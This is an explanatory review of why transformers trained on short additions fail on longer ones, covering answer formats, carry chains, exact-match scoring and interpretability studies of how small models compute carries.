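# Length generalisation in transformer arithmetic: direct answers, reversed digits and step-by-step traces

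## How a transformer writes out a sum, and what it means to generalise to longer numbers

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It writes text, including the answer to a sum, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Length generalisation is a model's ability to stay correct on inputs longer than any in its training data. A child who can add three-digit numbers in columns can add thirty-digit numbers the same way. Transformers that learn addition from short sums usually lack this ability. They often answer almost every sum of a familiar length correctly, but almost none that are longer by a digit or more.

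Researchers study length generalisation on arithmetic because they know the rule in full and control the data. A few lines of code can produce as many correct examples as an experiment needs and check every answer. Shintani (2026) calls addition "exact, synthetic, and exhaustively generable" in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, which trains a tiny model on all 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Adding a digit does not change the rule of addition, whereas longer passages of ordinary text tend to differ from shorter ones in subject and style. Memorising does not help much, since there are about 81 trillion ordered pairs of seven-digit numbers. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) notes that addition needs only single-digit sums and carries, yet networks often need far more examples than one would expect, even when the test problems have the same format as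 the training problems.

### From text to the next token

A transformer reads and writes tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. In large language models one token can hold several digits, and this affects their arithmetic. *Tokenization counts* (2024) describes a class of additions in which a model's first output token held the first three digits of the answer. The model always got those three digits right and the fourth wrong. Experiments on small models can avoid this complication by giving every character its own token. Lee, Lee and colleagues did this in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), training NanoGPT, a scaled-down version of the language model GPT-2 with about 10.6 million parameters, from random starting values. Their vocabulary for ordinary sums had 13 tokens: the ten digits, the plus sign, the equals sign and the line break. The text `128+367=` is then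 eight tokens.

Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises in turn. A layer has two main parts. Attention gives each position a weighted sum of information from other positions, with weights that the model computes from the vectors. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately, so one digit can affect another only through attention. In models that write text from left to right, attention is causal, meaning that each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). The vectors at the digits of 128 therefore contain no information about 367. The equals sign is the first position where the model can use both complete numbers and must produce a digit of the answer.

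After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it to the text and runs all its layers again to produce the next. It uses the same number of layers for a hard digit as for an easy one. NanoGPT has six layers, and the models that Jurafsky and Martin describe have from 12 to 96 or more. *Compressed Chain of Thought* (2024) argues that if a calculation needs more successive steps than the model has layers, a single pass can complete only part of it, although tokens already written can store partial results for the next pass to use. This is more an intuition than a theorem, because some calculations that people do step by step can also be done in fewer steps by working in parallel.

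Attention needs position information to distinguish 128 from 821, and most transformers supply it with a position encoding, a signal that marks each token's position. An absolute encoding assigns a vector to each position, while a relative encoding uses the distance between two tokens. NanoGPT learns its absolute vectors during training. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that a learned encoding of this kind has no vector for a position outside its fixed window.

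During training, the model learns to predict each digit of the answer from the correct digits before it. From the example `128+367=495`, it learns to predict 4 after `128+367=`, then 9 after `128+367=4`, then 5 after `128+367=49`. Researchers call this teacher forcing, because the prefix is always correct, even where the model would have produced a wrong digit. At test time, the model predicts from its own earlier digits, including any mistakes. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) uses this difference to separate two kinds of failure. In the first, the model predicts each token well from a correct prefix but goes wrong when it continues from its own output. In the second, it never learnt to predict some token, even when given a correct prefix.

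### Column addition as a rule

Number the columns from the right, so that column 1 holds the units. Let `a_i` and `b_i` be the two digits in column i, `c_i` the carry that arrives from the column to its right, and `s_i` the digit to write. The first carry, `c_1`, is 0, and every column follows the same two formulas:

```
s_i     = (a_i + b_i + c_i) mod 10
c_(i+1) = floor((a_i + b_i + c_i) / 10)
```

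To add two numbers by column, we work from right to left. In each column we add the digits and any carry, write the last digit of the total, and carry a 1 to the next column if the total is 10 or more. For 128+367, the units give 8+7=15, so we write 5 and carry 1. The tens give 2+6+1=9 and the hundreds give 1+3=4, so the sum is 495. A carry out of the leftmost column becomes an extra digit at the front.

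In each column, each digit has ten possible values and the carry has two, so the rule amounts to a table of 200 cases. Shintani observes that all 200 occur among the two-digit sums. If a model trained on every two-digit sum fails at three digits, the cause cannot be a table entry missing from its training data. The formulas also do not depend on the length of the numbers. A longer sum only requires applying them more times, from right to left, which is the opposite of the order in which people write the answer.

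### One sum in four formats

Lee and colleagues compared four ways of writing the same addition as training text. In the two traces below, A is the digit to write and C is the carry to the next column. The token counts are averages for three-digit addition. The "prompt" is the text given to the model, and the "completion" is the text it must write.

| Format | 128+367 in this format | Prompt | Completion | Total |
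|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | `128+367=495` | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Reversed | `$128+367=594$` | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Short trace | `A->5 , C->1`, then `A->9 , C->0`, then `A->4 , C->0.`, then `495` | 23 | 41 | 64 |
| Detailed trace | set out line by line below | 23 | 258 | 281 |

The totals of 13 and 15 tokens are for a sum with a four-digit answer and include the final line break. In both of those formats, 128+367 takes one token fewer. The trace prompts are longer because they include labels for the input and the target.

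The detailed trace writes out nearly everything that a person would keep in mind:

| Text the model writes | What it records |
|---|---|
| `[1,2,8] has 3 digits.` | The length of the first number; a matching line follows for 367 |
| `[1,2,8] + [3,6,7] , A=[] , C=0 , 8+7+0=15 , A->5 , C->1` | The units column, with no answer digits yet |
| `[1,2] + [3,6] , A=[5] , C=1 , 2+6+1=9 , A->9 , C->0` | The tens column, after dropping the used digits |
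| `[1] + [3] , A=[9,5] , C=0 , 1+3+0=4 , A->4 , C->0` | The hundreds column |
| `[] + [] , A=[4,9,5] C=0 , END` | No digits left to add |
| `4 9 5` | The answer, most significant digit first |

Much of the detailed trace is copying, because every line repeats the digits still to be added and the answer so far. Its length therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, while the short trace grows in proportion to the number of digits. Both traces start from the units digit and put the answer in its usual order only at the end.

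Reversed output is still a direct answer. The model writes the same digits as in the plain format, in the opposite order, without writing any carries or column totals. Reversal makes carries easier to handle because the model reaches each column after the one that supplies its carry. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) defines a step-by-step trace, which papers call a scratchpad or chain of thought, as intermediate tokens that the model outputs before it answers. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), which tests addition on Mamba, a different architecture from the transformer, makes the same distinction and lists the reversed answer among its settings without chain of thought.

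Two details of the reversed format complicate comparisons between studies. First, some researchers reverse the operands as well as the answer. *The Imitation Game* (2025) turns 123.45+67.89=191.34 into 54.321+98.76=43.191, whereas Lee and colleagues reverse only the answer. Second, Lee and colleagues' reversed format includes a pair of dollar signs that their plain format lacks. Adding the signs to plain sums raised accuracy on three-digit addition from 88.17% to 97.76%, so the signs account for part of any gap between the two formats. The reversed format still did better than plain sums with dollar signs, particularly when there were few training examples.

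### Which sums are longer, and which answers are right

A test is in distribution when its problems are new but come from the same lengths and the same sampling scheme as the training problems. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reports that most early work on transformer arithmetic stayed within this setting. The sampling scheme matters because uniform sampling produces few short sums. If one picks two numbers below 1,000 uniformly at random, both have three digits about 81% of the time, and both have a single digit only once in 10,000 pairs. Lee and colleagues corrected for this in their standard training set of 10,000 sums. They included all 100 one-digit sums, 900 two-digit sums and 9,000 three-digit sums, and balanced the set so that sums with no carry, one, two and three were equally common. They drew their test pairs uniformly from those not used in training,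 so the test covered the same range of lengths in different proportions and was not strictly in distribution.

Experimenters measure length generalisation by training a model on problems up to a maximum length L and testing it on longer ones. For addition, length usually means the number of digits in each operand. Kazemnejad and colleagues set L at 20 for most of their tasks and tested up to 40. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trained models on binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on numbers of up to 60, while Lee and colleagues trained a model on sums of up to seven digits and tested it on eight. Because the gap between training and test lengths varies so much, a report that a method "generalises" means little unless it gives both.

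The usual score is exact match, which counts an answer as right only if every output token is right. For 128+367, the answers 496 and 7 both score zero. This strictness makes scores fall with length even if the model gets no worse at individual digits. Suppose that each digit is right with probability p, whatever happens to the others. An answer of n digits is then entirely right with probability p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ:

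| Digits in the answer | 99.9% right per digit | 99% right per digit | 95% right per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.0% | 85.7% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 90.4% | 59.9% |
| 20 | 98.0% | 81.8% | 35.8% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 60.5% | 7.7% |

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on short multiplications and additions and found roughly this pattern, with accuracy falling approximately geometrically as the answer grew from one digit to five. They concede that the assumption of independent errors is false. When adding numbers, one wrong carry can spoil several neighbouring digits. If errors cluster in the hard sums, more of the other sums come out entirely right than the formula predicts. The value of p can also change as the output grows, and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that it does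 in large language models.

Errors compound more in traces than in direct answers because traces are much longer. Bachmann and Nagarajan calculate that with an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of at least one mistake reaches 0.86 by 200 tokens. A detailed trace for a three-digit sum takes 258 tokens. A trace can help only if its steps are easy enough to keep the error rate per token far below 1%.

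Compounding cannot explain a sudden collapse, though. A model that gets 99% of eight-digit answers entirely right should, at the same accuracy per digit, get about 98.9% of nine-digit answers right. If it scores near zero instead, its accuracy on at least some of the digits must have dropped sharply. Exact match does not show how many, because a model that always gets one digit of nine wrong scores zero, as does a model that writes nonsense. Some researchers therefore also report accuracy per token, measured with the correct prefix supplied. One of Shintani's models reached 85.4% on that measure in a test where its exact match was only 44.3%.

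## Direct answers: high accuracy at trained lengths, collapse beyond them

Accuracy usually collapses beyond trained lengths, both in pretrained models with hundreds of millions of parameters and in single-layer networks. The kinds of mistake vary between the models that fail. All the experiments in this section use direct answers, in the plain format unless stated otherwise.

### Early tests on pretrained models

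Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, trained T5, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, to answer questions such as "What is 52 plus 148?". They first tested it on sums no longer than those in training and varied how they wrote the numbers. With only 1,000 training examples and ordinary notation, the 220-million-parameter version scored zero on sums of five digits or more. With spaces between the digits, which give each digit its own token, accuracy did not fall to zero until 15 digits. Labelling each digit with its place value, so that 832 became `8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0`, kept accuracy close to 100% up to 15 digits. With 10 million examples, however, almost every notation passed 99.9% on 30-digit sums, so the labels mainly reduced the amount of training data needed.

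They trained four sizes of T5 on sums of up to 50 digits, with place labels, and tested them on numbers of about 60 digits. For comparison, they also trained each size on sums of up to 60 digits.

| Parameters | Trained to 60 digits, plain | Trained to 50 digits, plain | Trained to 50 digits, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 99.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 220 million | 100.0% | 86.2% | 0.0% |
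| 770 million | 99.9% | 44.2% | 0.3% |
| 3 billion | 100.0% | 98.8% | 97.4% |

The largest model was an exception to the collapse, but only when it was trained on long sums. After training on up to 15 digits, the three larger models all scored zero on 20-digit numbers. Results between these extremes were erratic. A 770-million-parameter model trained on up to 30 digits varied between 20% and 50% accuracy on 60-digit numbers during one training run, and increasing the number of training examples from 100,000 to 10 million barely changed that range. Changing the random seed for the training data could shift accuracy on longer numbers by 20 to 40 percentage points. Accuracy at trained lengths always reached 100%, so it was almost no use for predicting accuracy on longer sums.

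Reversed answers did worse than plain ones here, which surprised Nogueira and colleagues. They suspected that the plain format helps because its first place label commits the model to a length, whereas the reversed format leaves the length open until the model stops. They also saw models skip digits partway through an answer, across model sizes, amounts of data and test lengths. In one plain answer, a 770-million-parameter model wrote the labels correctly from `10e60` down to `10e38`, jumped to `10e27`, and then continued correctly to `10e0`, stopping in the right place but leaving out ten digits.

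Later that year Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained direct-answer models as a baseline for step-by-step traces. They wrote numbers with spaces between the digits and fine-tuned pretrained models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of one to eight digits. They tested on 10,000 new sums of the same lengths and 1,000 each of nine and ten digits. The direct-answer models failed completely on the nine- and ten-digit sums.

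This baseline is weaker evidence of a collapse than it looks, because even the largest model had not mastered sums of up to eight digits. Limited training may be part of the reason, since Nye and colleagues' models processed 160,000 examples, counting repeats, while the T5 models in the table above processed 12.8 million. In a more informative follow-up experiment, Nye and colleagues first trained a model to write out its steps and then retrained it to answer directly. It did no better than a model that had never been trained on the steps, so whatever it had learnt from them did not carry over to direct answers.

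### Unseen numbers and unseen lengths

It is hard to know which sums a pretrained model has already seen, so Lee and colleagues trained NanoGPT from random initial weights. For their main test on longer numbers, they trained it on 100,000 plain sums: 100 with one digit and 16,650 for each length from two to seven digits. The model learnt those lengths but could not add eight-digit numbers. Another model, trained on binary numbers of up to 10 digits, failed at 11, even though adding a column in binary involves only eight cases (each of the two digits and the carry is either 0 or 1).

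A model can also fail at an untrained length that lies between trained ones. Lee and colleagues removed every sum containing a two-digit number from their standard set of 10,000, which left 7,655 examples, and trained a model to write reversed answers. It could add one-digit and three-digit numbers but failed at both two and four digits. Because the model handled three-digit sums but not two-digit ones, the extra steps and chances of error in longer sums cannot fully explain the failures.

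Another experiment in the same paper is evidence against the idea that the model had memorised its training sums. Lee and colleagues chose 100, 200 or 500 of the roughly 1,000 numbers below 1,000 and removed every training sum containing any of them. They then tested the model on a general sample and on sums that contained an excluded number.

| Numbers excluded | Plain, general sample | Plain, excluded numbers | Reversed, general sample | Reversed, excluded numbers |
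|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.65% | n/a | 99.87% | n/a |
| 100 | 93.36% | 94.43% | 99.82% | 99.87% |
| 200 | 93.61% | 95.25% | 99.78% | 99.88% |
| 500 | 93.47% | 94.39% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

With 500 numbers excluded, the training sums came from about a quarter of the possible pairs, yet accuracy did not fall. Lee and colleagues suggest that leaving numbers out may even help, but the plain scores vary by about two to three percentage points between runs, more than the apparent gain. A model that had only stored answers would have failed every sum with an excluded number. Matrix completion, a more sophisticated method that the paper uses for comparison, would have failed them too. It treats the sums as a large addition table and fills gaps from the pattern of known entries, but it cannot recover an entirely blank row, and excluding a number blanks its whole row and column.

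In the first version of their paper, Lee and colleagues ran a harsher test, excluding a digit from one place instead of excluding whole numbers. The training data had no 5s in the units place but plenty in the tens and hundreds. On sums with a 5 in the units place, accuracy in the plain format was 76.7%, against 87.5% for a model trained without the exclusion. Accuracy in the reversed format dropped much further, from 99.9% to 66%. The missing examples would not affect a person using the column rule, because 5+8 works the same way in every column. The model had evidently transferred some but not all of what it learnt from one column to another. Lee and colleagues conclude that their models learn a mapping tied to the trained lengths, which is more than memorisation but less than an algorithm for addition.

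Other experiments show the same basic pattern. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports that transformers trained only on reversed addition perform poorly beyond the training length. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Mamba learnt five-digit addition perfectly but showed little or no length generalisation with either plain or reversed answers, so the failure is not limited to transformers. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, found that several models were almost perfectly accurate at trained lengths, but their accuracy dropped sharply beyond them. They also tested six remedies from the literature. Many extended the range of lengths, some considerably, but accuracy still collapsed at greater lengths. Relative position encodings can help, though how much depends on the design and the task.

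### A model that has seen every column case

Shintani's study gives the most detailed analysis of what a failing model gets wrong, which all these experiments leave open. It uses a model whose two-digit training sums cover all 200 cases of the column rule. The model has one layer and represents each token with 16 numbers, compared with 384 in NanoGPT. Shintani pads every number with zeros to a fixed width, so a training example looks like `49+07=056`.

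The first test uses the same sums, written in the layout for three-digit numbers, with one more zero at the front of each number. The scores below are averages over five training runs. The right-hand column is for a model that was also trained on the 10,000 sums in the wider layout.

| Test | Example | Trained on two-digit layout | Trained on both layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit sums | `49+07=056` | 92.0% | 58.9% |
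| Same sums, wider layout | `049+007=0056` | 0.08% | 44.3% |
| Three-digit sums, no carry into the hundreds | `241+320=0561` | 0.02% | 0.0% |

An extra zero thus took the model from 92% accuracy to about four correct answers in 5,000, even though it had trained on the same sums without the zero. Its absolute position encoding probably explains the drop. The extra zero moves the units digit of the first number from the second character to the third, where training examples always had a plus sign, and it pushes the last digits of the answer into positions that never held a digit in training. Shintani also tried four alternatives to the learned encoding, including one with no position information, and none exceeded 0.06% on the wider layout. Three of the four are simplified versions of published methods, so these results do not show that the published versions would fail.

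Training on both layouts helped with the wider layout but not with genuine three-digit sums. The model still got fewer than half of the wide-layout sums right, even though it had trained on all of them, and it became worse at two-digit sums. The network was apparently too small to fit both layouts well at once, so some of its later errors may come from its size rather than from anything general about transformers.

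Shintani next examined the hundreds digit. The largest two-digit sum is 99+99=198, so the hundreds digit of every training answer is 0 or 1, and it is 1 exactly when the tens column produces a carry. A model can therefore get this digit right throughout training by checking only for that carry, without ever adding two hundreds digits. For 289+173=462, this shortcut gives 1 instead of 4. To look for this behaviour, Shintani compared the scores the model assigns to candidate digits before it picks one. On all three kinds of three-digit test, the digit given by the shortcut scored well above the correct digit.

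Extra training data aimed at this error reversed the preference. Adding the same amount of duplicated old examples did not, so the content of the new data mattered, not just the extra training. Attention to the lower digits also fell, from roughly 0.64–0.70 to 0.35–0.44, as one would expect if the model had been using them to detect a carry. But exact-match accuracy rose only to 2.5–4.5%.

This happened because the model now often got the first digits of the answer right and the last digits wrong. On three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds, it wrote the first two of the four answer digits correctly 69% of the time, but the last two were also correct in only 5% of those cases. To find out what was missing, Shintani took a model with the carry error repaired and added equal amounts of four kinds of data.

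| Added training data | No carry into hundreds | Carry into hundreds | Carry into thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 31.0% | 41.6% | 39.0% |
| Upper digits only | 32.6% | 41.4% | 37.9% |
| Lower digits only | 39.6% | 51.2% | 46.8% |
| Lower digits, given the correct upper digits | 54.1% | 70.0% | 58.5% |

More practice on the upper digits hardly helped. Teaching the model which lower digits belonged with the upper digits it had already written worked best, and the methods ranked the same in a larger model with two layers. But the control already scored far above the 2.5–4.5% of the previous experiment, so much of the improvement between the two experiments must have come from training that this comparison does not isolate.

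In the larger model, nearly all the remaining errors with a correct top half were in the tens digit alone. It tended to be too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. Adding data aimed at this pattern raised accuracy on sums with a carry into the thousands from 66.4% to 82.2%, averaged over ten runs. These scores help diagnose the failure, but they don't measure length generalisation because the data added by this stage was aimed at three-digit addition.

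This is a single-author study of very small models, and its sequence of errors may not hold elsewhere, mainly because zero-padding fixes the position of every place value within a layout. In ordinary text, the units digit moves whenever a number gets longer. Shintani also infers the carry flag from outputs, scores and attention, without tracing the full computation through the model's weights.

### What random held-out sums can detect

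A random held-out test, which sets aside sums from the same pool as the training data, is a good check on memorisation. Excluding whole numbers, as Lee and colleagues did, makes it stricter. But Shintani's calculations show why it is a poor check on whether a model has a rule that works at other lengths. Suppose we train on a random 80% of the two-digit sums and test on the rest. A simple program that records the column cases in the training sums and reuses them gets every test sum right, because the training sums include every case the tests need. Each column case with an incoming carry occurs in 45 of the 10,000 sums, so it would be missing from the training data only if all 45 fell in the random fifth used for testing.

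Shintani compared this with splits that withhold something specific. The scores below are the program's, not a transformer's. In the last column, the program may also use a+b = b+a.

| What the split withholds | Column cases only | With a+b = b+a |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the sums | 100% | 100% |
| Certain pairs of units digits | 0% | 85.0% |
| Certain tens digits combined with a carry | 0% | 70.1% |
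| Sustained carries across columns | 0% | 0% |
| One of the two orders of a sum | 9.1% | 100% |

Barman and colleagues draw a more general conclusion from an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Kripke described an operation called "quus" that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit both operations equally well, and no number of further sums in that range can separate the two. Barman and colleagues apply this to any finite test, including tests on longer numbers. Strictly, they are right, because a model that succeeds at 20 digits may fail at 40. But success at 20 digits rules out every method that breaks down before then, which no number of three-digit tests can do.

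A low score on a longer test does not identify the cause of the failure. Shintani's original model scored almost zero on three-digit sums, but this does not show that carries were the problem. The model also scored almost zero on `049+007`, where only the positions of the digits had changed.

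## The carry problem: why the first digit written depends on the last digits read

A model that answers in the plain format writes the leftmost digit first, but that digit can depend on a carry that starts in the units column. In 381+619, the units make 1+9=10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The tens then make 8+1+1=10 and the hundreds 3+6+1=10, so the carry reaches the front and the sum is 1000. In 381+618, the units make 9, nothing carries, and the sum is 999. The two questions differ only in their final digit, yet the answers have no digit in common. The model must choose between 1 and 9 as the first digit before it has written any other column.

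Lee and colleagues state as a lemma that an algorithm writing the digits of a sum from most to least significant must have access to every digit of both numbers before it writes the first one. To prove this, suppose that an algorithm writes the first digit of the sum without reading one digit of the first number. Let the second number be all 9s, and let the first be all 0s except possibly in the unread place. The sum is all 9s if the unread digit is 0, but gains an extra digit at the front if it is 1. For example, 000+999=999 but 010+999=1009. An algorithm that has not read the tens digit receives the same input in both cases, so it must get at least one of them wrong.

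This is a worst-case claim. Any algorithm that skips a digit will fail on some pair of numbers, but most pairs are easier. In 128+367, the tens digits add up to 8, or 9 with a carry from the units. Neither total carries into the hundreds, so the first digit of the sum is 4 whatever the units are.

The lemma also concerns access to the digits, but a transformer already has access to all of them at the equals sign, and the difficulty is combining them. Lee and colleagues argue that the plain format is less accurate because it forces a model to learn a complicated function of all the digits at once. That cannot be the whole explanation, because adding dollar signs to their plain sums removed most of the accuracy gap without changing the order of the digits.

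### Columns that make, stop or pass on a carry

How far ahead a model needs to look depends on the column totals, meaning the sum of the two digits in each column before any carry arrives. If all digits are equally likely, the 100 possible pairs divide as follows:

| Column total | What the column does | Digit pairs | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Makes a carry, whether or not one arrives | 45 | 0.45 |
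| 8 or less | Stops any carry that arrives | 45 | 0.45 |
| Exactly 9 | Passes on a carry if one arrives | 10 | 0.10 |

The carry into a column depends on the nearest column to its right whose digits do not add up to 9. If they add up to 10 or more, a carry arrives. If they add up to 8 or less, or if there is no such column, no carry arrives.

In random sums this search is usually short. The nearest column is enough to determine the carry 90% of the time, and the nearest two are enough 99% of the time, so the average search covers only about 1.1 columns. A carry runs from the units to the front, as in 381+619, when the units digits total 10 or more and the digits in each of the other columns total 9. The probability of this is 0.45% for three-digit numbers and less than one in two billion for ten-digit numbers.

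### What a short lookahead gets right

Suppose a model uses only the k columns to the right of the one it is writing, and guesses if all of them total 9. It guesses with probability 10^-k, and is wrong about half the time when it does, because the first column beyond the 9s is as likely to produce a carry as not. The error rate per digit is therefore about 0.5 × 10^-k. If errors were independent, the model would get an n-digit sum entirely right with probability (1 − 0.5 × 10^-k)ⁿ.

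| Columns ahead (k) | Error per digit | Exact match, 10 digits | Exact match, 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59.9% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 95.1% | 60.6% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 99.5% | 95.1% |
| 4 | 0.005% | 99.95% | 99.5% |

These figures are approximate because errors in neighbouring columns are not independent, and because the last few digits of the answer have too few columns to their right to need a guess. For a model that uses only the two columns to the right of each digit, and always predicts no carry when those columns don't settle it, an exact count gives 96.4% at 10 digits and 64.0% at 100, slightly better than the table.

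Random test sums therefore hide the shortcut. Among 1,000 random ten-digit sums, only about three contain a carry that passes through three or more columns. A model that used only the next three columns to work out each carry would get nearly all the sums right, and its few errors would look like noise. On a hard-carry test, where one carry runs the full length of every sum, the same model would score zero if it defaulted to no carry when those columns didn't determine the carry. If it guessed at random instead, it could score at most about 50%, and only if its later digits were consistent with its first guess.

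In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) found that models that wrote plain answers, with markers identifying each digit's place, generalised to longer random sums but not to longer hard-carry sums.

The number of carries in a sum is a poor guide to its difficulty. The sum 555+555=1110 has three carries, but each column produces a carry whether or not it receives one, so a model can work out each digit by looking only one column to the right. Lee and colleagues balanced their training set by the number of carries, which does not balance how many columns a carry passes through.

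If a shortcut with k=2 worked equally well at every length, each extra digit would lower accuracy on random sums by only about half a percentage point. That is far too little to explain the collapse between seven and eight digits in Lee and colleagues' model, so something besides the short lookahead must contribute.

### Finding every carry at once

In principle, a model can write the most significant digit first and still get every sum right. The schoolbook method can take as many steps as there are columns, because each column needs the carry from the column to its right, so a fixed number of layers is not enough as the numbers grow. But each column's class depends only on its own two digits, so a network can compute all the classes in parallel. It can then find the nearest total other than 9 to the right of each column, again in parallel.

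Computer engineers call this approach carry lookahead and use it to speed up the circuits that add numbers. The idea is older than electronics: Charles Babbage designed mechanisms to anticipate carries for his nineteenth-century analytical engine. Here it is for 4728153+3271946=8000099, with the leftmost column first:

| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Column total** | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
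| **Class** | stop | pass | pass | pass | make | pass | pass |
| **Carry in** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Digit written** | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The first digit is 8 instead of 7 because of a carry that starts four columns to the right. A model that used only the next two or three columns would not have enough information to determine the digit.

The search can also proceed in pairs. Two neighbouring columns can be treated as one, which acts like the right column if the left one passes carries on, and like the left column otherwise. The same rule combines two pairs into a block of four, then two fours into a block of eight. Each round doubles the block size, so ten rounds cover 1,024 columns. Attention may need even fewer steps, since one lookup can compare many columns at once and circuits of fixed depth can perform addition.

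Zhou and colleagues wrote a version of carry lookahead in RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. For every column that makes a carry, their program finds the nearest column to the left whose total is not 9 and marks it as the end of the carry chain. For columns inside the chain, it uses the answer digit just written. If that digit includes a carry and the next column to the right totals 9, the carry must have come through that column, so its digit needs a carry too. The program is much longer than the one for reversed answers, but it has no loop that grows with the length of the numbers. A transformer could therefore represent the method, though training would not necessarily produce it.

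### What trained models do

The clearest example of a short lookahead comes from Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*. They trained one-layer models to add numbers of a fixed length in the plain format and examined in detail how a five-digit model works. To produce the thousands digit, each of the model's three attention heads (parts of the layer that gather information independently) deals with one column:

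- One head adds the two thousands digits and drops any carry, which leaves ten possible results.
- Another reads the hundreds and determines whether they make a carry, total exactly 9, or do neither.
- The remaining head reads the tens and determines only whether they make a carry.

The feed-forward network then maps each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations to an answer digit. Quirke and Barez did not test this step directly, but they did test the heads by replacing each head's output with its average. On sums that need no carries, disabling the head that adds the thousands raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, from 0.05 to 3.7. Disabling either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

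This method uses a lookahead of only two columns, so if the hundreds and the tens both total 9, it assumes that no carry arrives. Quirke and Barez predicted from their analysis that the model would fail on sums such as 445+555=1000, and it did, even though they had added sums with long carry chains to the training data.

The method covers the middle digits of the answer, and a simpler version covers the last two. The model computes the first two digits, which can depend on the longest carry chains, by a different method that Quirke and Barez did not work out. Average loss was highest on the tens digit, at 0.046, compared with 0.003 on the thousands digit. The carry into the tens depends only on the units, so a short lookahead cannot explain the higher loss there. Long carry chains cause this model's most predictable failures, but they are too rare to explain most of its remaining loss.

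Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) largely removed the failure in a sequel, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*. They trained 46 models, nearly all with at least two layers, on addition, subtraction or both. They altered 60% of the training examples to include more hard cases, for instance by changing digits so that more columns totalled 9. Of these models, 29 made fewer than ten errors on a million test questions. The accurate addition models could solve sums such as 5555555555+4444444448, in which one carry runs through the whole number.

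The smallest model that substantially reduced the loss had two layers and three heads. Two layers with two heads were not enough. With one layer, more hard examples sped up training but did not lower the final loss, and neither did extra attention heads.

Quirke and colleagues found the three column classes described above inside the accurate models. When they plotted the outputs of certain attention heads, the outputs formed three clusters, for columns that make a carry, columns that do not, and columns that total 9. Copying internal values from one sum into another that differed in the deciding carry changed only the answer digit that depended on that carry. Control swaps did not have this effect. When they kept 48 of a five-digit model's 152 components and replaced the others with their averages, the model retained 94% of its accuracy. It retained none when the 48 components were chosen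 at random.

These tests are good evidence that the models work out full carry chains, but how they do so is less certain. Quirke and colleagues propose an algorithm in which the model has resolved every carry by the time it reaches the equals sign, but their measurements suggest that it combines the columns later, when it writes each digit. The researchers also did not find a single head that picks out the deciding column.

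Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found a similar division of labour in two-layer models that read the whole sum at once instead of from left to right. The first layer mostly adds the digits in each column. In the second layer, attention determines which columns receive a carry, and the feed-forward network adds it. Kruthoff found the same arrangement in small models that write from left to right, but only suggestive evidence of it in three 7-billion-parameter language models.

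### One column ahead in language models

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that pretrained language models look only one column ahead. They tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit per token, and Llama-3-8B, which usually writes three. They first trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a value from a model's internal vectors. When Mistral and Gemma wrote the first digit of a three-digit answer, the probes identified the units digit less than 24% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance, and did notably better on the tens digit.

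The probe result is only weak evidence, because the first digit depends at most on whether the units make a carry, and a model could represent that without representing the exact units digit. A more direct test used five sets of 100 sums. The scores below are for the first digit of the answer.

| Tens column | Example | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total 8 or less, no carry from the units | 231+124=355 | 100% | 100% |
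| Total 8 or less, carry from the units | 236+125=361 | 100% | 99% |
| Total 10 or more | 252+163=415 | 100% | 99% |
| Total 9, carry from the units | 246+155=401 | 77% | 81% |
| Total 9, no carry from the units | 256+142=398 | 71% | 86% |

Nearly all the errors occur where the tens total 9, as expected from a one-column lookahead. But a model that did not use the units at all would average 50% over the last two rows. If it always added a carry, for instance, it would score 100% on one row and zero on the other. Both models score above 70% on both rows, so they must be using some information from the units, though not reliably.

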